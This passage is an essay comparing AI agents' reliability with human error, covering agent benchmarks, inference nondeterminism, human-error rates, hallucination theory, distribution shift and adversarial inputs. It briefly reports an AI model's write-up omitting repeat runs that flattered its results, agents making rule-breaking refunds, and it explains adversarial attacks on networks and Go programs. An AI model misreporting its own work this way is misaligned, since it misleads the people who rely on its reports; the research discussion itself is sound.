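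Most of the agents scored close to the maximum for robustness to broken tools and changed data formats, but they were less robust to reworded instructions. On GAIA, only one agent kept all of its accuracy when questions were phrased casually, and the worst affected kept about two thirds. Agents may handle broken tools better because a failed tool returns an error message, whereas they get no such signal when they misread a question. On GAIA, an agent that misreads a question may then follow the wrong line of research for many steps. The airline tasks allow fewer courses of action, and most of the leading models lost little accuracy there.

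Predictability improved in one respect. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual success, so a calibrated agent is right on 80% of the tasks where it claims 80% confidence. It improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's, although most agents remained badly overconfident on τ-bench. (Claude Opus 4.7 was the only one that was consistently underconfident on GAIA.)

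An agent can be well calibrated without helping users decide which answers to check. If it is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every task, its confidence is accurate on average but does not distinguish good answers from bad ones. To test this, Rabanser and colleagues paired each success with each failure and counted how often the success had the higher confidence. Random confidence would score about 0.5. The most accurate agent on the tracker scores 0.54, and the highest score is 0.75. On GAIA, this ability has not improved noticeably, and in some of the newest models it has got worse.

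The largest gains were in safety. On the airline tasks, Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 5%. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all models. The average severity of violations was similar, at 0.70 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.63 for GPT-5.2, on a scale where a medium violation counts as 0.5 and a high one as 1. GPT-5.2's average is rough because it comes from very few violations, but the newer model seems to do less harm mainly because it breaks rules less often.

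### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates how probable every possible token is, and the program running it normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls the randomness. The same question often gets different answers even at a temperature of zero, when the program always takes the most probable token and the answers should be identical.

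Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation to rounding. Computers store only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a program adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10^20 from 10^20 first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

A server handles requests from several users together in a batch, and the fastest order for adding numbers depends on the batch size. The number of other people using the service can therefore slightly change the calculation behind one person's answer. This usually makes no difference, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, the change can affect which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that choice.

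Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. The fix slows the model down. In a separate test with a smaller model, it lengthened a job from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) attributes the variation in SGLang, another program that runs language models, to the same cause and reports two training runs with identical results.

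In Turing's terms, this variation is not an error of functioning, since the hardware and software work as their designers intended. But it qualifies his remark that small disturbances don't grow in a digital machine, because a difference in the last digit of one sum can lead the system to output a different paragraph.

Removing the variation between runs would not make an agent dependable either. The agent would always give the same answer to the same text, but a customer who writes "Friday AM" instead of "Friday morning" may get a different booking. Such an agent could score perfectly on outcome consistency and still fail unpredictably depending on how people phrase their requests.

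### Limits of the study

The study has sources of variation besides rounding. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, but providers don't let users set it for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Those models ran with their default settings, so some of their inconsistency may come from ordinary random sampling. For the other models, the study may understate the variation users would see, since people who want the highest accuracy may need a temperature above zero.

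Two sets of tasks are also a narrow sample of what agents do. With only 26 airline tasks, each one accounts for almost four percentage points of an agent's accuracy. Each set used one scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools, and a different one might change the results. The safety scores depend on GPT-4o's judgement, which may be unreliable. The choice of measures is partly subjective, although Rabanser and colleagues chose theirs before running the experiments.

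The study covers no model released after May 2026. Its final version added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, all clearly more accurate than earlier models. On GAIA, however, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. GPT-5.5's consistency also varies widely by task. Princeton's *Agent* page, which includes the model's actions and costs in this measure, lists it as 0.84 on τ-bench but 0.61 on GAIA. The researchers had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8, and the 15 models do not include GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5 may be more reliable, but their high scores on other tests do not establish this, because accuracy and reliability have not risen together so far.

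The researchers also did not give people the same tests. A person who answered the same 165 questions five times, in five wordings, might not be perfectly consistent either.

### Is high accuracy enough?

A defender of the argument about brain-scale machines could reply that none of this will matter once machines are accurate enough, because an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent and can truthfully claim complete confidence. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep making the tests harder.

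Reliability is less clear when accuracy is just short of perfect. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 tasks a day at 99% accuracy, so it fails about ten times a day. If the failures always fall on the same few kinds of task, as agent A's do, staff can take over those tasks. If they fall at random, as agent B's do, outcome consistency is still 0.96 and the agent has a 95% chance of solving a task five times in a row. Both figures are high, but anyone who needs to catch the ten failures has to check all 1,000 results, unless the agent's confidence helps to identify them. If one failure in a hundred does serious damage, the agent will do serious damage about once every ten days.

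In their plain-language account, Rabanser and colleagues concede that people may come to tolerate a 1% failure rate even if the failures are unpredictable. For high-stakes work without supervision, they think accuracy would have to reach 99.9% to 99.999% before reliability stopped being a separate concern. At those rates, the agent with 1,000 tasks a day would fail between once a day and once every hundred days.

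They doubt that agents based on language models are on course for this. If the recent trend continued in a straight line, agents would become perfectly reliable within about three years, but in their judgement, going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They have not measured this and say they could be wrong.

The accuracy a system needs also depends on who sees its output first. A programmer who reviews every suggestion may lose little from an assistant that fails 10% of the time, but when an unattended agent issues refunds, each of its failures reaches a customer.

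## Which human errors a machine would escape

According to premise 3, people are unreliable because of faults specific to humans, such as fatigue and boredom. A machine without those faults would avoid only the errors they cause, so the gain in reliability depends on how much of human error that is. Psychologists and safety engineers have studied this for decades, mainly to prevent accidents in hospitals, on railways and in nuclear plants.

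### Kinds of human error

Researchers do not agree on a single definition of error. The psychologist James Reason defined it as the failure of planned actions to achieve their desired goal, according to *What do family physicians consider an error*, which collects definitions from the medical literature. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution* (2008), Reason classifies errors by where the failure occurs. A slip is when the plan was good but the person did something else, a lapse is when the person forgot part of the plan, and a mistake is when the person did what they intended but the plan was wrong.

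Suppose a bookkeeper is entering expenses in a spreadsheet (an example adapted from *Reducing number entry errors*). Hitting the wrong key is a slip, and forgetting a receipt is a lapse. Correctly entering the figures from the wrong receipts is a mistake. Entering a higher figure to claim more money is a violation. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, defines a violation as a deliberate deviation from a rule or procedure and counts it separately from error.

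The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen divided behaviour into three levels by how much thought it takes. At the skill-based level, people do practised tasks with little conscious attention, such as driving a familiar road. At the rule-based level, they recognise a type of situation and apply a learned rule, such as throwing water on a fire. At the knowledge-based level, they have no rule and must work out what to do, such as when finding the way out of an unfamiliar city without a map.

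NOPSEMA's *Human factors*, guidance from Australia's offshore energy regulator, assigns slips and lapses to the skill-based level and mistakes to the rule-based and knowledge-based levels. Throwing water on burning oil is a rule-based mistake, because a normally good rule does not fit the case. In Turing's example, the young Gauss makes the same kind of mistake when he uses the formula for evenly spaced numbers on a series with one number out of place. A visitor who follows a river because he wrongly assumes it runs south makes a knowledge-based mistake.

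Reason argues that errors are systematic rather than random. After being asked which tree an acorn comes from, what noise a frog makes and a few more questions whose answers rhyme with "oak", most people asked for the name of the white of an egg will say "yolk". Reason thinks that people who lack the attention or information to settle on the right response fall back on a frequent, familiar one that suits the context. The habit exists because it usually works well. He also calls absent-mindedness the penalty for being skilled, since someone who can carry out a routine without thinking can also do so at the wrong time.

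The argument that a brain-scale machine would avoid human error depends on human competence and human error having different causes. If Reason is right, they often have the same cause, and a machine that became competent in a similar way might make similar errors.

### How often people err

Engineers who assess the safety of a plant need to estimate how often its operators will go wrong. One widely used method is the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which dates from 1985. It gives each type of task a basic probability of error, then multiplies it for any conditions that make errors more likely. A NASA review of such methods lists these basic values, among others:

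| Type of task | Chance of error | About one error in |
|---|---|---|
| Totally unfamiliar, done at speed with no real idea of the consequences | 55% | 2 attempts |
| Complex, needing a high level of comprehension and skill | 16% | 6 attempts |
| Fairly simple, done rapidly or with little attention | 9% | 11 attempts |
| Routine, highly practised and rapid | 2% | 50 attempts |
| Completely familiar, done several times an hour by a trained and motivated person with time to correct errors | 0.04% | 2,500 attempts |

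Someone who did the last kind of task 40 times a day would make an error about once every three months of working days. People can therefore be very reliable, and their error rate varies by a factor of more than a thousand depending on the type of task.

These figures are rough. THERP, an older method that covers nuclear plants, uses many probabilities that its creators admitted were their own best judgement. They called this "a regrettable state of affairs". One analyst who worked on the space shuttle told NASA's reviewers that THERP consistently predicted more errors than astronauts made in simulators.

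Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, checked HEART's multipliers for the chance of human error against later research, using the 180 that met their standards out of about 25,000 papers and abstracts. Unfamiliarity with a task can multiply the chance of error by about 17, and time pressure by about 11. Physical state and wandering attention have smaller effects. Distraction multiplies the chance of error by up to 4, working at 3 a.m. instead of 4 p.m. by 2.4, boredom by 1.4, and each 24 hours of lost sleep by 1.2.

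Smaller effects can combine into a large one. Suppose a clerk who normally has a 2% chance of error on a routine task is working at 3 a.m. after missing a night's sleep, is bored and keeps getting interrupted. Multiplying the effects of these four conditions (2.4, 1.2, 1.4 and 4) gives about 16, which raises the chance of error to 32%. This is probably too high, because the multipliers are maximum values and the effects of lost sleep and the time of night overlap. A machine whose only advantage was escaping these conditions would still have a 2% chance of error, the same as a rested and attentive clerk.

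The multipliers don't show what share of all errors each condition causes, because that also depends on how common the condition is. Most people, for example, are distracted far more often than they face a totally unfamiliar task. Still, the two largest multipliers are for unfamiliarity and time pressure, which have little to do with having a human body.

### Fatigue, boredom and forgetting

A machine escapes most errors with bodily causes. A computer works as well at 3 a.m. as at 4 p.m., and boredom does not make it less accurate on its thousandth invoice. It can also avoid forgetting an intention before acting on it, as people do when they walk to the fridge and can't remember why. Reason describes this as perhaps the most common failure of stored memory. A calendar program set to send a reminder on Friday will send it that day.

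Some failures of attention have little to do with tiredness. In 1982, a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker along a route he normally drove in a single-decker. The top deck hit a low railway bridge and six people died. The driver told the inquest that he hadn't been thinking about which kind of bus he was driving. Reason puts about 40% of absent-minded slips in this category, where a strong habit takes over because attention is elsewhere. A route planner that compared the vehicle's height with the clearance of every bridge would not make this error. A learned system trained almost entirely on single-deckers might make it even without a lapse of attention.

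A machine would avoid some violations, such as inflating expenses, but not necessarily all of them. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up for Epoch AI did not mention the repeat runs that had made its results look better. That omission would mislead a reader just as a person's deliberate omission would, whether or not a model can act deliberately in the human sense.

### Very long inputs

Language models also tend to do worse as their input gets longer, a weakness that resembles fading attention. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi et al., 2025) tested models by hiding one relevant fact in a long text and asking a question that shared no key words with it. For example, the text might mention that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question would ask who has been to Dresden. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of the 13 models scored less than half of what they had scored on short texts. GPT-4o, one of the better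 models, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

Models make errors even in copying, which is about as mechanical as clerical work can be. In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) asked models to reproduce a text that repeated one word many times, with a slightly different word somewhere in it. Accuracy fell as the text grew.

Part of the reason may be how these models combine information. At each step, a model gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose the one relevant token gets 1,000 times the weight of each irrelevant token. Among 1,000 irrelevant tokens, it gets half the weight, but among 100,000 it gets only about 1%. This can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), Du and colleagues prevented models from giving any weight to the irrelevant tokens, and performance still fell as the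 input got longer.

Newer models handle long inputs much better. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% on a test in which a model must find one of eight near-identical requests in about a million tokens of text. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about four months earlier, scored 18.5%. Machines also have a counterpart to human forgetting. GPT-6 Astra did much worse on ARC-AGI-3 when the setup didn't preserve its reasoning.

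These weaknesses are easier to clear than fatigue. A model regains its accuracy when it starts again with a short input, whereas a tired clerk is still tired when she moves on to the next account. A machine would avoid errors with bodily causes, but it may lose accuracy for other reasons when it has to work through a very long document.

### Limited time and computation

People often take shortcuts because careful reasoning is slow. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-Rational Analysis*, argue that many apparent biases are efficient uses of limited time and computation. On their account, a good way of thinking is one that maximises

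expected benefit of the decision − cost of the thinking

A method that makes small errors can therefore be better than one that makes none, if the second takes much longer.

One example is anchoring, the tendency to start from a convenient number and adjust it too little. Suppose someone has to guess the temperature at which water boils on top of Mount Everest. She knows that it boils at 100°C at sea level and that the answer must be lower, so she starts at 100°C and adjusts down. The true figure is about 70°C, so her starting point is 30 degrees too high. If each step of thought halves the remaining error, it falls to 15 degrees, then 7.5, then 3.75. Suppose also that a step is worth the effort only if it removes at least 3 degrees of error. The third step removes 3.75 degrees, but a fourth would remove less than 2, so she should stop after three and guess about 74°C. Her guess is still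 biased towards the starting point, but reducing the bias further wouldn't be worth the effort.

A machine that followed the same procedure with the same penalty per step would stop at the same place, with the same bias. If the penalty were a tenth as large, it would take six steps and end up less than half a degree too high. This is a problem for the argument about brain-scale machines, which assumes that the machine has only as much computation as a brain. Errors caused by a shortage of computation would shrink with a larger machine or a longer deadline, but a brain-scale machine would have the same shortage as a brain.

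This may overstate the difficulty for the machine, for two reasons. First, the brain is often limited by its conscious workspace, which Reason describes as extremely small, rather than by its total computation. A machine with the same total computation could hold thousands of intermediate results exactly, as a calculator or a spreadsheet does with far less. Second, the machine could spend all its computation on one question, while a brain must also keep a body running.

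Critics of Lieder and Griffiths also point out that almost any bias can look efficient if a theorist can decide how heavily to penalise time and errors after seeing the behaviour. The theory is more convincing when it predicts how a bias will change. In experiments published in 2018, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues found that people adjusted their first guesses less when the penalty for taking time was higher, and more when the penalty for errors was higher. This supports the theory's account of anchoring, but the theory has not passed a comparable test for every bias.

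### Missing or misleading evidence

One of Reason's examples of a rule-based mistake is a family doctor who misses meningitis in a feverish child during a flu epidemic. If the child had a telltale rash that the doctor was too tired to look for, a machine might have caught it. But early meningitis can look just like flu. Suppose it always does, and that one in 1,000 feverish children has it. A doctor who diagnoses flu every time will be wrong once in 1,000 cases, and no machine given only the same symptoms can be right more often.

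The machine could order a test or ask to see the child again the next day, but so could the doctor. This would give either of them better evidence, but it would not improve their reasoning from the evidence they already had. Misleading evidence, such as the bookkeeper's mistyped figure, causes the same problem.

A learned system can train on more medical cases than any doctor could read about in a lifetime, so fewer situations will be unfamiliar to it. Since unfamiliarity has the largest multiplier in HEART, this could be a much bigger advantage than never getting tired. But the advantage comes from wider experience, so it disappears in situations the system's training did not cover.

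### Consistency and bias

Removing fatigue and distraction mainly makes judgement more consistent. To see how much that helps, it is useful to split error into bias, the systematic part that repeats, and variance, which measures the random part that changes from one attempt to the next. If scatter is the standard deviation of the random part, the average squared error is

mean squared error = bias² + scatter²

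Suppose a surveyor values houses £3,000 too high on average, and her valuations scatter around that average with a standard deviation of £4,000. In thousands of pounds, her mean squared error is 3² + 4² = 25. A copy of her without the scatter would have a mean squared error of 9. But a rule that was £6,000 too high every time would have a mean squared error of 36, making it less accurate than the surveyor despite being consistent. A rule with no scatter is more accurate than she is only if its bias is below £5,000.

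Researchers have copied people's judgement by recording a person's decisions on many cases, fitting a simple formula that predicts those decisions from the facts of each case, and then using the formula in the person's place. They call this bootstrapping, though it is different from the statistical method of the same name. The formula contains no knowledge that the person lacks and is fitted without the correct answers, so any improvement over the person comes mainly from consistency.

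Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, combined 35 studies of this kind, covering 52 tasks that ranged from predicting bankruptcies to estimating marathon times. They measured accuracy as the correlation between judgements and outcomes, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. Leaving aside any knowledge that a simple formula can't capture,

judge's accuracy = knowledge × predictability × consistency

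where knowledge is how well the judge's weighting of the facts matches the best weighting, and predictability is how well the facts can predict the outcome at all. A perfectly consistent copy has a consistency of 1. If the judge's knowledge is 0.8, predictability is 0.75 and consistency is 0.8, the judge scores 0.48 and the copy 0.60.

The gains were smaller. Kaufmann and Wittmann count the copy as more accurate in 42 of the 52 tasks, although several of the margins round to zero. The average gain in correlation was 0.07, with 0.12 for novices and only 0.03 for experts, a gain that could be due to chance. In one study, where clinical experts estimated people's intelligence from inkblot tests, the copies did clearly worse. This may be because a simple formula leaves out whatever an expert notices about unusual combinations of facts. When Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected a subset of the data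 for measurement error and similar problems, the average gain rose to 0.23, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on the method of analysis.

For experts, then, consistency alone seems to bring a modest improvement. The AI agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested were not perfectly consistent either.

### Formulas against experts

Better evidence for the argument comes from formulas fitted to actual outcomes, which can reduce bias as well as scatter. The psychologist Paul Meehl started this line of research with his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), which reviewed about 20 studies comparing two ways of predicting things such as whether a prisoner would break parole. In the clinical method, a person forms a judgement from the facts, sometimes after talking to colleagues. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation turns the facts into a prediction.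 The mechanical method did at least as well in every study, according to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996).

*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) extended the comparison to 136 studies of health and human behaviour. On a common scale, mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the mechanical method was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the clinicians were substantially better in 6% to 16%. The rest showed little difference. More experienced clinicians did not close the gap, and clinicians did relatively worse when they had information from interviews.

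These results support the weak version of the argument, because the machine made fewer errors than trained people at the same work. Doing so can take very little computation. Many of the formulas were simple enough to work out by hand, so their advantage came from weighting the facts well and in the same way every time.

Kaufmann and Wittmann note that Grove and colleagues covered medical and psychological decisions, so their findings may not apply to horse races, weather or stock prices. The studies also required an outcome that researchers could check and facts that they could put into a formula, and people had to choose which facts to measure. Meehl himself described a case where a person would do better. A formula might correctly predict that a professor goes to the cinema every Friday, but anyone who knew that he had just broken his leg would expect him to stay at home. An equation with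 no variable for broken legs can't take the injury into account, although a learned system that reads ordinary language might.

More recent medical evidence is less favourable to formulas. A 2024 review, *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, found 41 studies that directly compared doctors' judgement with statistical models for predicting how patients would fare. Doctors were about as good as the models, and sometimes better, at discrimination, which means telling patients who will have a given outcome from those who won't. However, 39 of the 41 studies had a high risk of bias from flaws in their design or analysis, so the review is weak evidence for either side.

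How well the formulas perform also depends on what researchers fitted them to. A formula fitted to parole outcomes can correct a parole officer's prejudices, but one fitted to the officer's past decisions will consistently reproduce those prejudices. Systems that learn from human writing can pick up human biases in a similar way.

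## Why systems that learn from data make mistakes

A learned system would make mistakes even if its training data contained no errors or human bias, because the data would still be finite. Suppose a firm trains a program to approve or refuse expense claims, and describes each claim by ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether there is a receipt and whether the amount is over £100. That allows 2^10, or 1,024, kinds of claim. If the training examples show the right decision for 1,000 of them, a rule can approve or refuse each of the other 24 independently, so 2^24 rules (almost 17 million) fit every example but differ on the remaining claims.

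The examples can't determine which of these rules is right. The program arrives at one because its design favours some rules, usually simpler ones, over others. This is sensible, since most expense policies are fairly simple. But a similar preference led the young Gauss to the wrong total, and is why Turing expected induction to go wrong occasionally. More examples help, but with 40 facts per claim instead of ten, there would be about a trillion kinds of claim, far more than any firm will ever process.

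A preference for simple rules does not help a system learn facts that follow no rule. A stranger's birthday cannot be worked out from her name or job, so a system that has not seen the date in training can only guess or decline to answer.

### Facts without a pattern

Language models often guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none in the right season. Researchers call this kind of plausible, confident falsehood a hallucination, although it has little in common with human hallucinations.

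The paper traces hallucinations to the two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns from a very large collection of text how probable different pieces of text are. In post-training, developers adjust the resulting base model to behave like a useful assistant.

For the first stage, Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-trained base model should produce some errors even if its training text contains none. Pretraining aims to match the probabilities of the language as a whole, including statements missing from the training text. A model could avoid errors by always saying "I don't know" or by only reciting its training documents, but it would not match those probabilities.

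The proof compares producing statements with judging them. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones drawn from the language and half random falsehoods. Any language model can sort the pile if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. A model that sorts badly is giving some false statements as much probability as true ones, so it will sometimes produce them. The result is

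share of false outputs ≥ 2 × sorting error − V/E − δ

where V is the number of acceptable answers to a question and E is the number of wrong ones. For a birthday, the acceptable answers are the right date and "I don't know", and there are 364 wrong dates, so V/E is about half a percentage point. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between how much probability the model gives to everything above the threshold and how much those statements really deserve. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model that gave them too much or too little could improve its training score simply by rescaling.

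The size of the sorting error depends on how many facts the training text leaves out. Turing devised a way to estimate how much a sample is missing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species she has seen only once, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next bird will belong to a species she has never seen. In the same way, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, many other birthdays probably don't appear at all, and a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts some corrections, which come to about two percentage points with 100 million training examples and perfect calibration, leaving a minimum of about 18%. Birthdays that the text mentions many times, such as Einstein's, are not at risk.

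Other false statements come from a poor model rather than a missing fact. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, partly because it receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and got it right. More computation at the time of answering can therefore fix letter-counting errors, but it can't supply a fact missing from the model's training data, such as a person's birthday.

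Kalai and colleagues think hallucination is avoidable. A system that used a calculator and a database of answers, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Their theorem applies to base models, which have to cover the whole language, and it assumes that whatever is in the training text is valid. *Innovation* (2026), a later paper on the same theory, points out that this can have odd results. It explains that in the original 2024 version, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain. Hallucinations would then include true statements missing from Wikipedia but not false ones copied from it.

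### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't because developers want high scores on well-known tests, and most of those tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of getting a date right, guessing earns a tenth of a point on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing always gives a higher expected score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

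Penalties change this. If a wrong answer costs c points and the model has a probability p of being right, the expected score from answering is

p − c(1 − p)

which is above zero only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). Suppose a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 60% sure expects to lose 0.6 of a point by answering, and one that is 80% sure expects to gain 0.2. It breaks even at exactly 75%. To set the break-even point at any chosen confidence t, the penalty should be t/(1 − t), which is 1 point for 50% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for 75%, but its own formula gives 3.)

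Students guess for the same reason, and some exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalised wrong answers to discourage it. Kalai and colleagues note that people also learn outside exams, where making up a fact such as a birthday soon leads to embarrassment. They want the main benchmarks to state a confidence threshold in the instructions, because another specialised hallucination test would do little while all the other benchmarks still reward guessing.

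This would remove the reason to guess, but a model also needs a reliable estimate of how likely each of its answers is to be right. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' stated confidence often distinguished poorly between successes and failures. A model with that weakness would decline some questions it could have answered and still get others wrong.

### How often current models state falsehoods

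*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that does penalise wrong answers. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. A right answer adds a point, a wrong answer subtracts one, and declining to answer scores zero. The total is scaled from −100 to 100. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs it, reported that the best models scored only slightly above zero.

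They now do much better. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which uses a revised and harder set of questions, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score, at 67. It gets 79% of the questions right, and its score implies that it gets about 12% wrong and declines or only partly answers the other 9%.

The company also publishes a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among responses that were not fully correct. Fable 5.2's rate is more than half, so when it doesn't answer correctly, it usually gives a wrong answer instead of declining. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest rate, 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. A model can get a low rate by answering few questions correctly and declining most of the others, so the rate needs to be read alongside accuracy.

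Accuracy can rise without any gain in the net score, as results for two earlier Anthropic models show. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Fable 5 but was also more likely to give a wrong answer when it didn't know the right one. The table shows the scores calculated from the published rates, and what they would have been with a 3-point penalty for each wrong answer.

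| | Right | Wrong | Score if a wrong answer costs 1 | Score if a wrong answer costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 22.0% | 43 | −1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 23.8% | 43 | −4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (harder questions) | 79% | 12% | 67 | 43 |

With the larger penalty, both older models would have scored worse than a program that declined every question. This comparison is a little unfair, because the models weren't told about the penalty and might have declined more often if they had been. Fable 5.1 declined only 6.6% of the questions, and Claude Opus 5 declined 12.2%.

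OpenAI changed the hallucination rate it reported for GPT-6 Astra from 4.2% to 2% within a few hours. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) compared archived copies of the launch announcement and found that the rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol had also changed, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI described the changes as fixes that gave its best estimate of performance. These rates are not comparable with Artificial Analysis' rates, and such a large revision in so short a time makes them weak evidence of how often users will encounter false statements.

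### Unfamiliar situations

The theory of Kalai and colleagues mostly assumes that people ask a model the kind of question it was trained on. Errors usually increase when the situations in use differ from those in training, which is called distribution shift.

Suppose a program misreads 1% of domestic invoices and 40% of foreign ones, because it saw few foreign invoices in training. If a firm tests it on last year's invoices, of which 1% were foreign, the measured error rate will be about 1.4%. If the firm then opens an office abroad and the share of foreign invoices rises to 30%, the error rate will rise to 12.7%, even though the program hasn't changed.

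R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues demonstrated the effect in language models with a simple cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message says, but in their 2024 study GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a likely sentence and only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. OpenAI's later reasoning model o1 did better on both kinds but still showed a gap. Current models may decode both kinds easily, but the experiment shows that a system can favour what is common in its training text even when the task has an exact procedure.

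People, like systems that learn from data, sometimes give a familiar response where a different one is needed. In Reason's example, people call the white of an egg the yolk. Proofreaders miss misprints because they read the word they expect, and a visitor from a country that drives on the right looks the wrong way before crossing a London street. But the visitor probably knows that he is abroad and can slow down, whereas a learned system may have no way to detect that a case is unusual. It may also fail on cases that are common in human life but were rare in its data.

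### Accidental cues

A system can also do well in training for the wrong reason. Training reinforces the use of any feature that helps predict the right answer, including one that correlates with the answer only by coincidence.

John Zech and colleagues found a clear case in 2018, when they trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. About 34% of the X-rays from one hospital, Mount Sinai in New York, showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% at another. The networks could identify almost perfectly which hospital an X-ray came from, partly from details such as the metal markers that technicians place in the corner. Ranking patients only by hospital would put a patient with pneumonia above one without it 86% of the time. The network trained on both hospitals ranked such pairs correctly 93% of the time on new X-rays from the same two places, but only 82% of the time at a third hospital,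 where being able to distinguish the first two didn't help.

A language model may respond to a sentence's grammar instead of its meaning. Chantal Shaib and colleagues reported in 2025 that models learn to associate certain sentence patterns with certain topics. A model trained on many questions structured like "Where is Paris located?" may answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same grammatical pattern but makes no sense.

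People also rely on accidental cues, and prejudice is often an example. An interviewer may hire people from her own university because the last two were good. But a machine's cues are harder to guess. No radiologist would think of diagnosing pneumonia from a marker in the corner of an X-ray, so no one would think to check whether a network does, and we can't always find out which cues a network used. The remedy is to test the system somewhere the coincidence doesn't hold, as Zech and colleagues did.

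### Inputs made to mislead

Someone who wants a system to fail can search for inputs that cause errors. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues took a photograph that a network classified as a panda and changed every pixel by less than 1% of its range. The picture looked the same to people, but the network classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

Goodfellow's explanation is that many tiny changes add up. Suppose an image consists of 150,000 numbers between 0 and 1, and a network multiplies each by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results to get a score for "gibbon". Changing each number by 0.007 in a random direction typically moves the score by only about 0.03, because most of the changes cancel. If an attacker makes each change in the direction that raises the score, none cancel and the score rises by 10.5. Real networks are more complicated, but for small changes they often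 behave roughly like this.

Newer systems can also be misled by irrelevant text. In 2025, Meghana Rajeev and colleagues found that adding an unrelated sentence to a mathematics problem, such as one about cats sleeping for most of their lives, more than doubled the chance that a reasoning model would answer wrongly. They found these sentences using a cheaper model, and the sentences also misled stronger ones.

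KataGo, a Go program, plays better than any human. Tony Wang and colleagues trained an opponent that beat it in more than 97% of games, mainly by getting it to form a ring of stones that it then failed to protect from capture. A strong amateur, Kellin Pelrine, learned this method and won 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help during play. After KataGo's developers trained it to resist this attack, researchers found others that worked. So a system can be far above human level on average and still make a blunder that a good club player would avoid.

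Con artists and stage magicians mislead people, and optical illusions work on nearly everyone. In 2018, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues showed that images altered to fool neural networks also mislead people who see them for less than a tenth of a second, though people mostly recover when given more time. A machine has the further disadvantage that an attacker can privately test thousands of inputs on one copy and then use the successful one on every other copy, while a con artist usually gets only one attempt at each victim.

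### How human error enters the machine

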